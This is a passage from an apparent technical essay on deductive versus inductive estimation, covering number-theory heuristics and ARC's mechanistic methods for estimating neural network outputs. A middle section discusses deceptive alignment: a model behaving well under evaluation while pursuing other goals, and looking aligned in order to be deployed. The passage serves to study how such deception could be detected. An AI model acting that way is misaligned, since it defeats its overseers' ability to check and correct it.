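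These failures have a common cause in the Riemann zeta function, a function of complex numbers whose zeros determine how the primes are distributed. L(x) is roughly √x times the sum of −0.68 and a series of waves, one for each pair of zeros. The −0.68 makes L(x) negative most of the time, but now and then enough waves peak together to outweigh it. Each wave repeats at regular intervals of log x. The slowest completes a cycle each time x grows by about 56%, so the first 906 million values of x include only about 46 of its cycles. L(x) also changes by just 1 at each step, so a thousand consecutive tests at large x give hardly more information than one. Counting tested cases therefore greatly overstates the strength of the evidence.

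Haselgrove, Littlewood, and Odlyzko and te Riele all found these errors by working from the zeros, not by testing more cases. In 1942, well before anyone disproved Pólya's and Mertens's conjectures, Albert Ingham showed that each could be true only if infinitely many exact linear relations held among the heights of the zeros. Nobody had any reason to expect such relations. Presuming that there were none meant rejecting both conjectures, although every case computed by then supported them.

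In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak used a similar presumption to estimate how often the prime count exceeds li(x). Assuming the Riemann hypothesis and no linear relations among the heights of the zeros, they found that it does so for about 0.00000026 of all x, or roughly 1 in 4 million, measured on a logarithmic scale. This deductive estimate of a rare event was made without any observed examples.

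The presumption's predictions depend on which quantities we apply it to. If we instead treat the nonzero values of μ as independent coin tosses, M(x) should lie outside Mertens's limits about 20% of the time. This model correctly implies that the conjecture is false, but it also implies that counterexamples are easy to find, and Hurst searched up to 10¹⁶ without finding any.

### What the Riemann hypothesis settles

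The waves in L(x) have size √x only if the zeros that produce them all lie on a particular line in the complex plane. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that they do. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude and written as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The following day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that the code proves the correct statement and that several independent checkers accept it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check that also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis, which mathematicians use to study primes in arithmetic progressions.

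For the Liouville function, the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a bound on the sum: for every ε > 0 there is a constant K such that

|L(x)| ≤ K x^(1/2 + ε).

The share of numbers up to x with an even number of prime factors therefore approaches one half almost as quickly as the share of heads in x coin tosses. The prime number theorem is much weaker. Wang and Yi (2026) note in *Dynamical generalizations of the two-point Chowla conjecture* that it is equivalent to the statement that L(x)/x tends to zero, which does not specify how quickly.

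Pólya's and Mertens's conjectures would each have implied the Riemann hypothesis, but the hypothesis doesn't imply either of them, because the ε in the bound allows L(x) to become positive and M(x) to exceed √x.

The bound also does not show that the values of λ are independent of one another. ARC has written that their independence would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, but this seems to be a mistake, because sums can stay small even when neighbouring terms are strongly dependent. For example, the sums of the sequence +1, −1, +1, −1, … never exceed 1, far below the bound, yet each term completely determines the next.

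The relevant statement is a separate conjecture that Sarvadaman Chowla made in 1965. It holds that for any distinct shifts h₁, …, hₖ, the average of

λ(n + h₁) λ(n + h₂) ⋯ λ(n + hₖ)

over n up to N tends to zero as N grows. With one shift, this is again equivalent to the prime number theorem. With two, it means that λ(n) and λ(n + 1), for example, are uncorrelated in the long run. OpenAI proved the two-shift case in 2026, and Wang and Yi have since extended the result to other functions of the number of prime factors. For three or more shifts, mathematicians have proved only weaker versions that involve some extra averaging. Huo, Lian and Ouyang (2026), in *Odd order cases of Chowla's averages over arbitrary rectangles*, added another on 1 December 2026. Hardly anything is known about a broader conjecture that combines Chowla's with Hardy and Littlewood's predictions about primes, according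 to *On the Hardy–Littlewood–Chowla conjecture* (2026).

Even a full proof of Chowla's conjecture would not show that all the values of λ are independent. Multiplying a number by 2 adds one prime factor, so λ(2n) = −λ(n) for every n. In general λ(mn) = λ(m)λ(n), so the values at the primes determine all the others. Chowla's conjecture is about numbers a fixed distance apart, so it does not rule out these exact relations between multiples. An estimator that presumes every pair of values to be uncorrelated is therefore wrong about n and 2n, although this is easy to correct once someone points it out.

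### A random model of the primes

Sometimes the missing structure is much harder to notice. In 1936 Harald Cramér proposed treating the primes as a random set that contains each number n independently with probability 1/log n. The model is wrong in some ways, since it produces even primes greater than 2 and gives 6,247 as the expected number of twin prime pairs below a million. But one might expect these errors to average out in a count of all the primes in a fairly long interval. For any fixed c greater than 2, under the model, an interval of length (log x)^c starting at x should contain about (log x)^(c − 1) primes, with a percentage error that tends to zero as x grows.

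Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that this is false. For any fixed c greater than 1, some intervals contain more primes than predicted and others fewer, by a percentage that does not shrink to zero as x grows.

The proof begins with Q, the product of all primes up to some number z. It uses a large table in which each row is an interval of U consecutive numbers starting just after a multiple of Q, so all the numbers in a column have the same remainder when divided by Q. If this remainder shares a factor with Q, every number in the column is a multiple of some prime up to z, so the column contains no primes greater than z. The primes are spread almost evenly over the other columns. The average number of primes in a row therefore depends on how many of the numbers from 1 to U have no prime factor up to z.

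In a long enough range, the proportion of numbers with no prime factor up to z is the product of (1 − 1/p) over the primes p up to z, which is about 0.561/log z. Between 1 and z², any such number must be 1 or a prime, so there are about z²/(2 log z) of them, a proportion of 0.5/log z, which is 11% lower. Cramér's model effectively assumes that the proportion from 1 to U is the same as in a long range. When U = z², the average row therefore has 11% fewer primes than the model predicts, and at least one row must fall at least that far short. Other choices of U give a surplus.

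A small numerical check would not have revealed the problem. For z = 100, there are 1,205 numbers up to 10,000 with no prime factor up to 100, and the product predicts 1,203. At z = 10⁶ the actual count is about 7% below the prediction, and the gap approaches 11% very slowly. Anyone who generalised from a test at z = 100 would have wrongly concluded, by induction, that the deductive model's assumption holds for larger z.

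In 1995 Andrew Granville repaired the model by first removing all multiples of the small primes, up to a limit that grows with x. He then chose at random among the remaining numbers, with a higher probability to make up for the ones removed. This is the same kind of correction as in the twin prime table, but applied to every small prime at once. The repaired model reproduces both the Hardy–Littlewood constant for twin primes and Maier's irregular intervals.

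ARC believes that whenever a heuristic argument fails, there is a more sophisticated one that accounts for the failure. Cramér's model and the twin prime and Sudoku estimates fit this view. The belief is hard to test, however, because a failure without a known repair can always be attributed to an argument that nobody has found yet. Even if a better argument exists, people may not know they need it. Maier's theorem came 49 years after Cramér's model, and until then nothing in the model's calculations indicated that its predictions for these intervals were wrong.

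The repair also changes a prediction that nobody can check by computation. Cramér's model implies that the largest gaps between primes near x should be about (log x)² long, while Granville's version suggests that some should be at least 1.12 times as long. Excluding the first few primes, the highest ratio of a gap to (log x)² in tables of record gaps is about 0.92, which is compatible with either model. The Riemann hypothesis implies an upper limit, but only of order √x log x. For x near 10¹⁸, that is tens of billions, while both models predict gaps of no more than about two thousand.

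## What counts as deductive: randomness, observed outputs and mixed methods

Estimates for neural networks are harder to classify as deductive or inductive than the examples from number theory, because many methods both use the weights and run the network on chosen inputs. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives a rough test that a deductive method avoids random and pseudorandom sampling, but says this isn't entirely correct. In 2026 ARC launched a public contest to estimate the average outputs of random networks. AIcrowd's *Problem setup*, written for that contest, is stricter and describes mechanistic estimation as using mathematical properties of a network instead of running it. Both tests usually give the right answer, but the definition of a deductive estimate depends on what the estimator assumes about inputs it hasn't examined.

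### Randomness and running the network

A program that samples inputs usually takes them from a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short starting number, the seed, into a long string that looks random. The same seed always produces the same inputs and therefore the same estimate. Wu considers a version without randomness, which runs the network on the generator's output for every possible seed and averages the results. With a 20-bit seed, that takes about a million runs. This method is deterministic but still inductive, because it extends the average over those million inputs to all the others with no explanation of why they should be alike.

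A harder case would arise if somebody proved that a generator fools every circuit up to a certain size. The average over seeds would then be provably close to the truth for any such circuit, without assuming that unseen inputs resemble seen ones. But the proof would be about the generator, and would apply to every small circuit whatever its wiring. It seems best not to call this estimate deductive, since it isn't derived from the structure of the particular circuit. Wu makes a similar judgement about obfuscated proofs. Cryptographers can scramble a proof so thoroughly that no efficient observer can tell it from a scrambled version of a different, equally long proof of the same theorem. The scrambled proof is still valid, but Wu wouldn't count it as deductive.

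A deductive estimator may also make random choices. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), Mike Winer of ARC allows it to pick at random which cases to examine closely, as long as it does not assume that the other cases resemble them.

A deductive estimator may also run the network. In one of ARC's examples, a circuit has 100 input bits, but only the first 10 affect its output, and it returns 1 for 49% of the 1,024 possible settings of those 10 bits. Nothing explains the 49%, so the estimator has to run the circuit on all 1,024 settings. Each run gives the output for 2⁹⁰ inputs, because an explanation has already shown that the other 90 bits make no difference.

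If there is only time for 512 runs, the estimator uses 1/2 as its estimate for each setting it hasn't tried. If the 1,024 outputs behave like coin tosses, the expected squared error is 512 × (1/4)/1,024², or 1/8,192. For 512 random samples it is 1/2,048, four times as much.

### One hundred identical outputs

Suppose a circuit with n input bits returns 1 on each of 100 different inputs, and nobody has supplied an explanation. What is its average output over all 2ⁿ inputs? Sampling gives 1. A deductive estimator that began with a guess of 1/2 for every input now counts the 100 known outputs as 1 and leaves the others at 1/2:

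[100 + (2ⁿ − 100)/2] / 2ⁿ = (2ⁿ⁻¹ + 50) / 2ⁿ.

Wu gives this formula. ARC gives the corresponding one for an initial guess of 0, which is 100/2ⁿ.

| Input bits n | Possible inputs | Sampling | Deductive, initial guess 1/2 | Deductive, initial guess 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.098 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 | 0.50005 | 0.000095 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1 | 0.5 + 4 × 10⁻²⁹ | 8 × 10⁻²⁹ |

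When n is 7, only 28 inputs remain unchecked, so the true average must lie between 0.78 and 1. When n is 100, the observed outputs hardly change the estimate, because nothing links them to the unseen outputs.

For large n, the answer depends almost entirely on the initial guess, and there may be several reasonable ones. Wu gives the example of estimating the number of twin prime pairs below 1,000 with no arguments at all. The estimate could be 500, if each pair of numbers two apart has an even chance of being a prime pair, or 250, if each number separately has an even chance of being prime. The true number is 35. Such a guess can still be deductive, because that depends on how someone reached it, not on how accurate it is. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* counts a guess of 10% accuracy for a model that chooses among ten numbers as a mechanistic estimate, though a very crude one.

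Winer applies the same rule to estimating the average of the Liouville function λ over the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. The function is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the others. Both methods start with the sum of λ over m of these numbers. Sampling divides that sum by m. The deductive estimator divides it by 2³⁰, on the presumption that λ averages zero and that its values are unrelated. If 1,000 values add up to −14, sampling gives −0.014 and the deductive estimate is −0.000000013.

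The deductive estimate is much better here. The true average should be roughly 1/√(2³⁰), or 0.00003, whereas 1,000 samples have a typical error of 0.03. Sampling would need about a billion draws to do as well. But Winer warns that such an estimator could perform terribly, because it relies on presumptions. Mathematicians have proved the first presumption, that λ averages zero in the long run, but not the second. If some other function were +1 for 60% of numbers and −1 for the rest, its true average would be 0.2. Sampling would find this easily, but an estimator that presumed an average of zero would stay near zero until someone had computed a large share of the values or explained the excess of +1s.

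An explanation can also connect seen values to unseen ones. Since λ(2n) = −λ(n), computing λ(n) also determines λ(2n), and the two cancel in the sum. An estimator that uses this fact relies on a proven relation to infer a value it hasn't examined.

### Correlations measured inside a network

A method can look inside a network and still be inductive. Winer's working definition of "mechanistic" is that one never assumes unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, for any object, including the network's parts. It rules out four assumptions:

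- A model's average loss is low because its loss was low on 100 random inputs.
- A neuron in layer 6 and another in layer 8 are correlated because their activations were correlated on 100 sampled inputs.
- The same two neurons are correlated because they were correlated on 100 samples from a description of layer 4 that was itself calculated mechanistically.
- A very complicated object, built mechanistically from the model, behaves on average as it did on 100 samples.

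The last two matter because they exclude methods that start deductively and then sample. A correct description of layer 4 doesn't make it safe to infer what happens in layer 8 from 100 samples.

In simple cases, the correlation between two units can be calculated directly from their weights. Suppose two units receive the same two independent standard Gaussian inputs, one with weights 1 and 2 and the other with weights 2 and 1. Before any activation function is applied, their weighted sums have covariance 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 and variance 5 each, so their correlation is 4/5. Running the units on 100 random inputs would also give about 0.8, with a typical error of 0.04, but that would be inductive evidence.

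Much of the evidence in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, is inductive in this sense. Researchers often record a neuron's activations on a large collection of texts and label the neuron by what the strongest examples have in common, or they switch it off and measure the average change in loss on a set of test inputs. Either way, they assume that other inputs would give similar results. This can be excellent evidence about ordinary inputs, but it is weaker for unusual ones. For example, a neuron that responds to French in a million sampled sentences might also respond to a secret password that appears in none of them. Interpretability research is deductive when researchers read a mechanism directly from the weights, which is sometimes possible in small models.

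### Parts that cannot conspire

Winer also associates mechanistic methods with dividing a large and possibly dangerous object into parts that cannot combine to produce deception, though this property is probably much weaker than the definition. The danger is deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training while pursuing a different goal that it would act on later. A single neuron is too simple to produce deception, but checking neurons one at a time would be useless because any deception would lie in how they interact. The parts therefore have to be simple and independent. Many of ARC's algorithms express the final estimate as a combination of terms that are, as far as anyone knows, uncorrelated.

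In the Liouville example, each of the 2³⁰ terms can change the average by at most about a billionth. If the terms are unrelated, their combined effect is typically about 0.00003, but if they are correlated, the average could be anywhere from −1 to 1. Making the parts simple therefore does little to prevent large errors unless the parts are also independent. In a neural network, the estimator will usually have presumed independence without proof, and that presumption would fail in a deceptive model.

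### Methods that mix the two

Wu and colleagues compare deductive estimation to solving an integral with a formula instead of averaging the function's values at random points. Most integrals have no such formula, so computers approximate them numerically. Covariance propagation, which models each layer of a network as a Gaussian, requires the average product of two ReLU outputs with correlated inputs, and computing this generally means approximating an integral over a plane.

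Wu thinks a numerical method, even a randomised one, is acceptable here because two dimensions are few enough to explore the whole space. Each pair of units is a separate problem, so a grid with 100 points in each direction has 10,000 points per pair, however wide the network is. Treating a layer of 256 units as one problem would require 100²⁵⁶ points. Wu admits that the argument would make more sense if the space were finite, and that numerical methods reduce the estimate's "deductiveness". The alternative is to apply the ReLU to one unit at a time, which needs no two-dimensional integral but is slower and probably less accurate. Numerical approximation is almost impossible to avoid entirely, because even the tail of a one-dimensional Gaussian has no closed formula.

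If the numerical method is random, it breaks Winer's rule against sampling from a calculated description. A fixed grid largely avoids this conflict, because the function is known and one can bound how much it changes between neighbouring points.

Quasi-Monte Carlo also uses carefully spaced points, but applies them to the whole network. In its basic form it is deterministic. The Koksma–Hlawka inequality shows that its error is at most the unevenness of the points multiplied by a measure of how much the function varies. A useful bound on that variation, derived from the weights, would give a deductive guarantee. For networks with hundreds of inputs such bounds are generally far too large to help, so users rely on the chosen points being representative, which makes the method inductive in practice. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of methods from the contest, groups the randomised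 version with Monte Carlo.

Control variates separate the deductive part of an estimate, a function with a known average, more cleanly from the inductive part, which is sampled. The method chooses a function that resembles the network and samples only the difference between the two. For example, ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. If x follows a standard Gaussian, the average of x/2 is exactly 0 by symmetry, so only |x|/2 needs sampling. This reduces the variance from 0.341 to 0.091, so about a quarter as many samples give the same accuracy. Antithetic pairing, which runs the network on both x and −x, also cancels x/2. According to the census, only even functions, which have the same value at x and −x, are useful as control variates once the inputs are paired.

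Importance sampling can use a network's structure to decide where to sample. For the earlier network ReLU(x − 10), the bias shows that only inputs above 10 give a positive output, so one can draw x from a Gaussian centred on 10 and multiply each result by e^(50 − 10x) to correct for the change of distribution. A thousand draws are enough to estimate the probability of a positive output, 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴, to within about 11%. Plain sampling would need more than 10²⁵ draws for similar accuracy.

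The estimate is still an average over observed cases, so it is inductive, and it can miss inputs outside the chosen region. The network ReLU(|x| − 10) is also positive for inputs below −10, which doubles the probability. A thousand draws centred on 10 would almost certainly include none of those inputs, so the estimate would be the same as before, with no sign of the error.

Bayesian quadrature is harder to classify. It starts with a probability distribution over the functions the network might compute, updates it on some observed outputs, and returns the expected average. Usually the starting distribution makes nearby inputs likely to have similar outputs, so the method generalises from seen inputs to unseen ones. But if the distribution treats every output as an independent fair coin toss, the estimate for the 100 identical outputs is exactly the one given by the deductive formula, (2ⁿ⁻¹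 + 50)/2ⁿ. The classification therefore depends on where the assumed correlations come from. If someone derived them from the network's structure, the whole calculation would be deductive even though it uses observed outputs.

Methods built for the contest can combine several of these ideas. *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026) describes an entry for networks with 32 layers. The entry runs quasi-Monte Carlo points through the first 31 layers, pulls the resulting statistics towards an analytic Gaussian estimate, and computes the final layer with a Gaussian formula. It then applies a correction trained in advance. The final layer's formula is deductive, but its inputs come partly from samples. The trained correction is inductive in a different way, because it relies on a new network resembling those used to train it.

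The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't apply a strict rule to methods that mix deduction with sampling. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) say that ARC is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, but make an exception for clever ones based on interesting structural observations.

### Is it irrational not to generalise?

ARC admits that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic", and Winer tells readers not to expect a complete one. This is a weakness, because a conjecture about what mechanistic estimators can achieve is not yet a mathematical statement if two people can agree on how an algorithm works and still disagree about whether it is mechanistic. ARC responds that its researchers have strong enough opinions about particular cases to guide their work. The vagueness matters little when comparing accuracy, since an estimate's error doesn't depend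 on how the method is classified. It matters more for safety claims, which rely on deductive estimates being harder to fool than samples.

The rule about observed outputs also looks irrational, because it can give estimates that would be terrible for betting. If a circuit with 100 input bits returns 1 on 100 random inputs, almost anyone would expect the next output to be 1, but the deductive estimate remains close to 1/2. If the outputs were independent fair coin tosses, the probability of 100 ones in a row would be about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Even someone who initially gave a one-in-a-billion chance to the circuit always returning 1 should now favour that over coin tosses by about 10²¹ to 1.

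Wu replies that a Bayesian observer uses both inductive and deductive evidence, while the ideal estimator G is meant to use only deductive evidence. On this view, the estimate of 1/2 reflects how much the available explanations account for, and the gap between 1/2 and 1 means that they are missing something. ARC believes that if the circuit always returns 1, a short explanation of why exists. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano compares this to a search algorithm that someone expects to work 1% of the time but that works 99% of the time. Christiano thinks that in nearly every such case, people have eventually understood the system well enough for their analysis to agree with the result.

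This is a reasonable defence of the rule as a research method, but anyone who wants the most accurate estimate should use the samples too. And if researchers use samples to guide the search, adding explanations until the deductive estimate matches the observed average, the match is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right.

ARC's other reason for the restriction is that the model may have been selected to look good on whatever people check. Suppose 1 means acceptable behaviour, and training has rejected every model that returned 0 on the test inputs. A safe model and one that merely looks safe would both return 1 on all of them, so the results would not distinguish the two. Christiano writes that current AI systems are already fully aware when someone is evaluating them, and that a system that wanted wide deployment would do whatever it took to look aligned. In *Mechanistic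 estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC hopes that deductive estimates could reveal deceptive alignment even if a model looks harmless on every training input.

Selection is less of a problem when the tests are fresh random samples. If a finished model passes 3,000 new tests drawn at random from D, and the grader is reliable, the earlier 3/N bound still puts its failure rate on D below 0.1%, even if someone built the model to deceive. The restriction is more useful for failures too rare to appear in the sample, and for inputs unlike those in D.

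ARC accepts inductive evidence about the world, so the input distribution can be learned from samples as long as the analysis of the model itself is mechanistic. No analysis of a chatbot's weights can determine, for example, how often people ask for help with homework. Winer justifies treating the model differently by arguing that training has optimised its parameters to look good to people, possibly by fooling them, whereas nothing has optimised nature in this way.

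Estimating the input distribution from samples and then calculating the average output can be more accurate than running the samples through the network and averaging the results. For example, suppose the inputs to ReLU(x) come from a Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which is in fact 0. Estimating the mean from T inputs and calculating the average output from that estimate gives a squared error of about 0.25/T, compared with 0.34/T for averaging the T outputs.

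In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi, who left ARC in January 2025, doubts that this division will be easy to maintain. Matolcsi notes that some regularities, such as "Obama" following "Barack", have no deeper explanation, so an estimator has to accept them from observation. But it must not accept from observation alone that the model always behaves nicely when asked to, because a deceptive model could show the same pattern.

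In a 2026 reply, ARC said that the estimator may learn facts about the data by observation, but has to explain everything the network computes from the data. For example, it should work out from the weights how much a chess-playing model's chance of winning falls when it loses its queen. ARC had previously considered treating some facts of this kind as inexplicable. The reply adds that the facts learned by observation should be as simple as possible. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, while a rule that the model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself.

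That line is clear for chess, where the rules define every game. It is less clear for a language model trained on text from people or other AI systems, because some of that text may be written to mislead. Winer makes an exception for deliberately poisoned data. ARC has spent little time on how to learn facts from real data, and plans to test its approach once it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

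## Carrying a distribution through a network layer by layer

Starting from a fixed input distribution, a deductive estimator works out how each layer changes it, until it reaches the output. Doing this exactly is possible in principle, but the distributions soon become too complicated to write down. A layer of 256 ReLU units with 256 inputs typically divides the input space into 2²⁵⁶ regions, one for each combination of active and inactive units, and the layer applies a different linear formula in each. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, note that computing the output distribution exactly is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast method that works for every network.

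### Exact steps and projections

Wu's thesis proposes a family of approximate methods, deduction-projection estimators, which combine two kinds of step:

- A deduction step is a provably exact operation that computes a new state from the current one.
- A projection step replaces a complicated state with a simpler one that approximates it.

The projections are the only approximate step. Without them, the calculation would give the exact answer but would usually take far too long.

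For a neural network, the states are distributions of activations. The designer chooses a family of manageable distributions, a measure of how close two distributions are, and a way to find the closest member of the family to any given distribution. The estimator then runs a simple loop:

1. Start with the input distribution, projected onto the family if it isn't already a member.
2. Push the current distribution through the next layer exactly.
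3. Replace the result with the closest member of the family.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the last layer, and return the mean of the final distribution.

The universal estimator G requires explanations as inputs, but this loop has no obvious place for them. Wu suggests that the designer builds them in by choosing the family and the projection. Choosing a family of Gaussians, for instance, amounts to claiming that only a layer's means and covariances matter. If that claim is wrong, later steps cannot recover the information that the projection discarded.

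### Covariance propagation

When the approximating family is Gaussian, the method is covariance propagation. Wu measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/q) under the true density p, where q is the approximation. Only the term −E[log q] depends on q. When q is Gaussian, log q is a quadratic function of the activations, so its average under p depends only on p's mean and covariance. The best q is therefore the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as p, so each layer requires only those two quantities.

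The linear part of a layer is easy. If the previous activations have mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, and the layer multiplies them by a weight matrix A and adds biases b, then the totals have

mean Aμ + b and covariance AΣAᵀ.

Both are exact for any distribution, Gaussian or not.

Next comes the ReLU. Suppose a unit's total is z = μ + σt, where t is a standard Gaussian, and let α = μ/σ. The total is positive when t > −α, which has probability Φ(α), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Write φ for its density (not, as earlier, for the activation function). The average of t over the region t > −α, counting the rest as zero, is the integral of tφ(t) from −α upwards. This equals φ(α), because the derivative of φ(t) is −tφ(t). Hence

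E[ReLU(z)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ).

Similar steps give E[ReLU(z)²] = (μ² + σ²)Φ(α) + μσφ(α), and subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance.

The covariance of two ReLU outputs is harder because, as noted earlier, it requires a two-dimensional integral. If both totals have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the average of ReLU(z₁)ReLU(z₂) is

[√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)] / 2π.

For other means, the covariance involves the probability that two correlated Gaussians both fall below given limits. Kuang and Lin give exact covariances in terms of this probability for ReLU and several other activation functions. They call this a closed form, although a computer still has to approximate the probability numerically.

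Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, use a series instead. Let C be the covariance of the two totals, and let cₖ(i) be the kth derivative of unit i's average output with respect to the mean of its total. Then

Cov[ReLU(z₁), ReLU(z₂)] = c₁(1)c₁(2)C + c₂(1)c₂(2)C²/2 + c₃(1)c₃(2)C³/6 + …

For ReLU, c₁ is Φ(α), the probability that the unit is active, so the first term is Φ(α₁)Φ(α₂)C. Wright and colleagues tested the series on pairs with standard deviation 1, correlation 0.5 and means between −5 and 5. The largest error was about 0.02 with one term and 0.0004 with four.

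Applying the ReLU to one unit at a time gives the same answer as the first term, although Wu considered this alternative less accurate. The covariance of ReLU(z₁) with z₁ is Φ(α₁)σ₁². Since z₂ can be written as a multiple of z₁ plus independent noise, the covariance of ReLU(z₁) with z₂ is Φ(α₁)C. If we then project back to a Gaussian and apply the ReLU to z₂, the same rule multiplies the covariance by Φ(α₂), which gives Φ(α₁)Φ(α₂)C. The method need not be slow either, since each pair of units takes only a couple of multiplications.

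### A network small enough to check by hand

Let x be a standard Gaussian input, and let the first hidden layer have two units, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x). The second layer has one unit, and we want its average output. Covariance propagation gives the correct average if that unit is ReLU(h₁ − h₂) but not if it is ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 3).

Both hidden units have the mean of 0.399 and variance of 0.341 given earlier for ReLU(x). For every input, at least one of them is 0, so their product is always 0 and their covariance is 0 − 0.399² = −0.159.

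| How the estimator treats h₁ and h₂ | Covariance used | Estimate for ReLU(h₁ − h₂) | Estimate for ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As independent | 0 | 0.329 | 9.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| With the first term of the series | −0.25 | 0.434 | 9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| With the exact covariance | −0.159 | 0.399 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| True average | −0.159 | 0.399 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ |

The difference h₁ − h₂ has mean 0, so the formula for the average of a ReLU reduces to σφ(0), or 0.399σ. If h₁ and h₂ were independent, the variance of the difference would be 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682. Then σ would be 0.826 and the estimate 0.329, which is 17% too low. Including the covariance adds 2 × 0.159, which brings the variance to exactly 1 and the estimate to 0.399. This is the true value, because h₁ − h₂ equals x, which is Gaussian, as the formula assumes.

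Presuming independence can cause much larger errors than this. In an example from Kuang and Lin, each of m hidden units is a copy of x, and the output is their average. The output therefore equals x, which has variance 1, but an estimator that treats the copies as independent gives it a variance of 1/m.

In the second version of the output unit, h₁ + h₂ equals |x|. Its mean is 0.798 and its variance is 0.682 − 0.318 = 0.363, so its standard deviation is 0.603. Covariance propagation gets all of these right. It then treats h₁ + h₂ − 3 as a Gaussian with mean −2.202, which puts zero 3.65 standard deviations above the mean. The formula gives

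−2.202 × Φ(−3.65) + 0.603 × φ(−3.65) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻⁵.

The true average is 2[φ(3) − 3Φ(−3)] = 7.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is 40 times as large. The error comes from the shape of the distribution of |x|. Its values can't go below 0, so they bunch up on the left and trail off slowly to the right. The probability that |x| exceeds 3 is 0.0027, whereas for a Gaussian with the same mean and variance it is only 0.00013.

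The independence estimate, 9.7 × 10⁻⁴, is much closer to the truth, but only because it overstates the variance of h₁ + h₂, which happens to offset the Gaussian's thin tail. The first term of the series gives −0.25 for the covariance, which makes the variance too small. This error is modest for the first output, but in the tail it makes the estimate too low by a factor of about 80,000.

The Gaussian assumption can also overestimate a tail. Kuang and Lin describe a hidden unit that is 0 or 2 with equal probability, followed by a unit that fires only when its input exceeds 3. The second unit never fires, but a Gaussian with the first unit's mean and variance, both 1, exceeds 3 about 2.3% of the time. The resulting error in the final estimate grows with the weight on the second unit's output, so it can be arbitrarily large.

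### Cumulants

To correct for shape, an estimator has to track more than means and covariances. A natural choice is the cumulants, which extend both to any number of variables. The first-order cumulant of X is its mean, and the second-order cumulant κ(X, Y) is the covariance. Higher ones follow from the partition formula: to get the average of a product, consider every way of dividing the variables into groups, multiply the cumulants of the groups, and add up the results. Three variables can be divided in five ways, so

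E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y, Z) + κ(Y)κ(X, Z) + κ(Z)κ(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, Z).

The last term, the third-order cumulant, is what remains after subtracting the terms made from means and covariances. Setting X, Y and Z all equal to |x| gives 1.596 = 0.508 + 3 × 0.290 + κ₃, so the third cumulant κ₃ of |x| is 0.218. It is positive because |x| has a long right tail.

For a Gaussian, every cumulant above second order is zero. A cumulant is also zero whenever its variables split into two groups that are independent of each other. Setting an unknown cumulant to zero therefore extends the presumption of independence to three or more quantities at once.

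Cumulant propagation tracks every cumulant up to some order K and assumes that nearly all the others are zero. Wu and colleagues developed it for wide random networks, where the higher cumulants are expected to be small because each unit's total is a weighted sum of many activations. By the central limit theorem, such sums tend to be close to Gaussian. In a random network of width n, the covariance between two different totals is typically about 1/√n and a third-order cumulant about 1/n. At width 256, these are 1/16 and 1/256.

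The linear step is still exact. Each third-order cumulant of the new totals is a sum over triples of old units:

κ(zᵢ, zⱼ, zₖ) = Σ AᵢₐAⱼᵦAₖ꜀ κ(hₐ, hᵦ, h꜀), summed over a, b and c,

where the subscripts on h stand for the old units a, b and c. Higher orders work the same way.

From K = 3 onwards, as Wu notes, the method has no neat interpretation as projection onto a simpler family. This is because, by a theorem of Józef Marcinkiewicz, no probability distribution has a nonzero third cumulant and only zeros after it. The tracked cumulants still partly describe the true distribution, but the simplest distribution built from them may not be a valid probability distribution. For example, correcting a Gaussian for the third cumulant of |x| in the standard way gives a probability of about −0.5% that |x| is below −1.

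### Hermite expansions

To pass cumulants through an activation function g, Wu and colleagues replace g with a sum of Hermite polynomials. The first few are 1, t, t² − 1 and t³ − 3t. Under a standard Gaussian, the average product of any two different Hermite polynomials is zero, so each captures a part of g that the others miss. For a unit with mean μ and standard deviation σ, with t = (z − μ)/σ, the expansion is

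g(z) = c₀ + c₁σt + c₂σ²(t² − 1)/2 + c₃σ³(t³ − 3t)/6 + …

The coefficients are the same derivatives cₖ as in the covariance series, and c₀ is the average output under a Gaussian. For a ReLU with a standard Gaussian input, the expansion begins

ReLU(t) = 0.399 + 0.5t + 0.199(t² − 1) + …

Stopping the Hermite expansion at any degree gives the polynomial of that degree with the smallest mean squared error under the Gaussian. A Taylor series would not work for ReLU, which has a corner at zero. Even for a smooth function, it would give infinitely many terms that contain only means and variances and don't shrink as the network gets wider. The Hermite coefficients already include all of these terms.

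If z is not quite Gaussian, averaging the expansion term by term gives

E[g(z)] = c₀ + c₃κ₃/6 + c₄κ₄/24 + …

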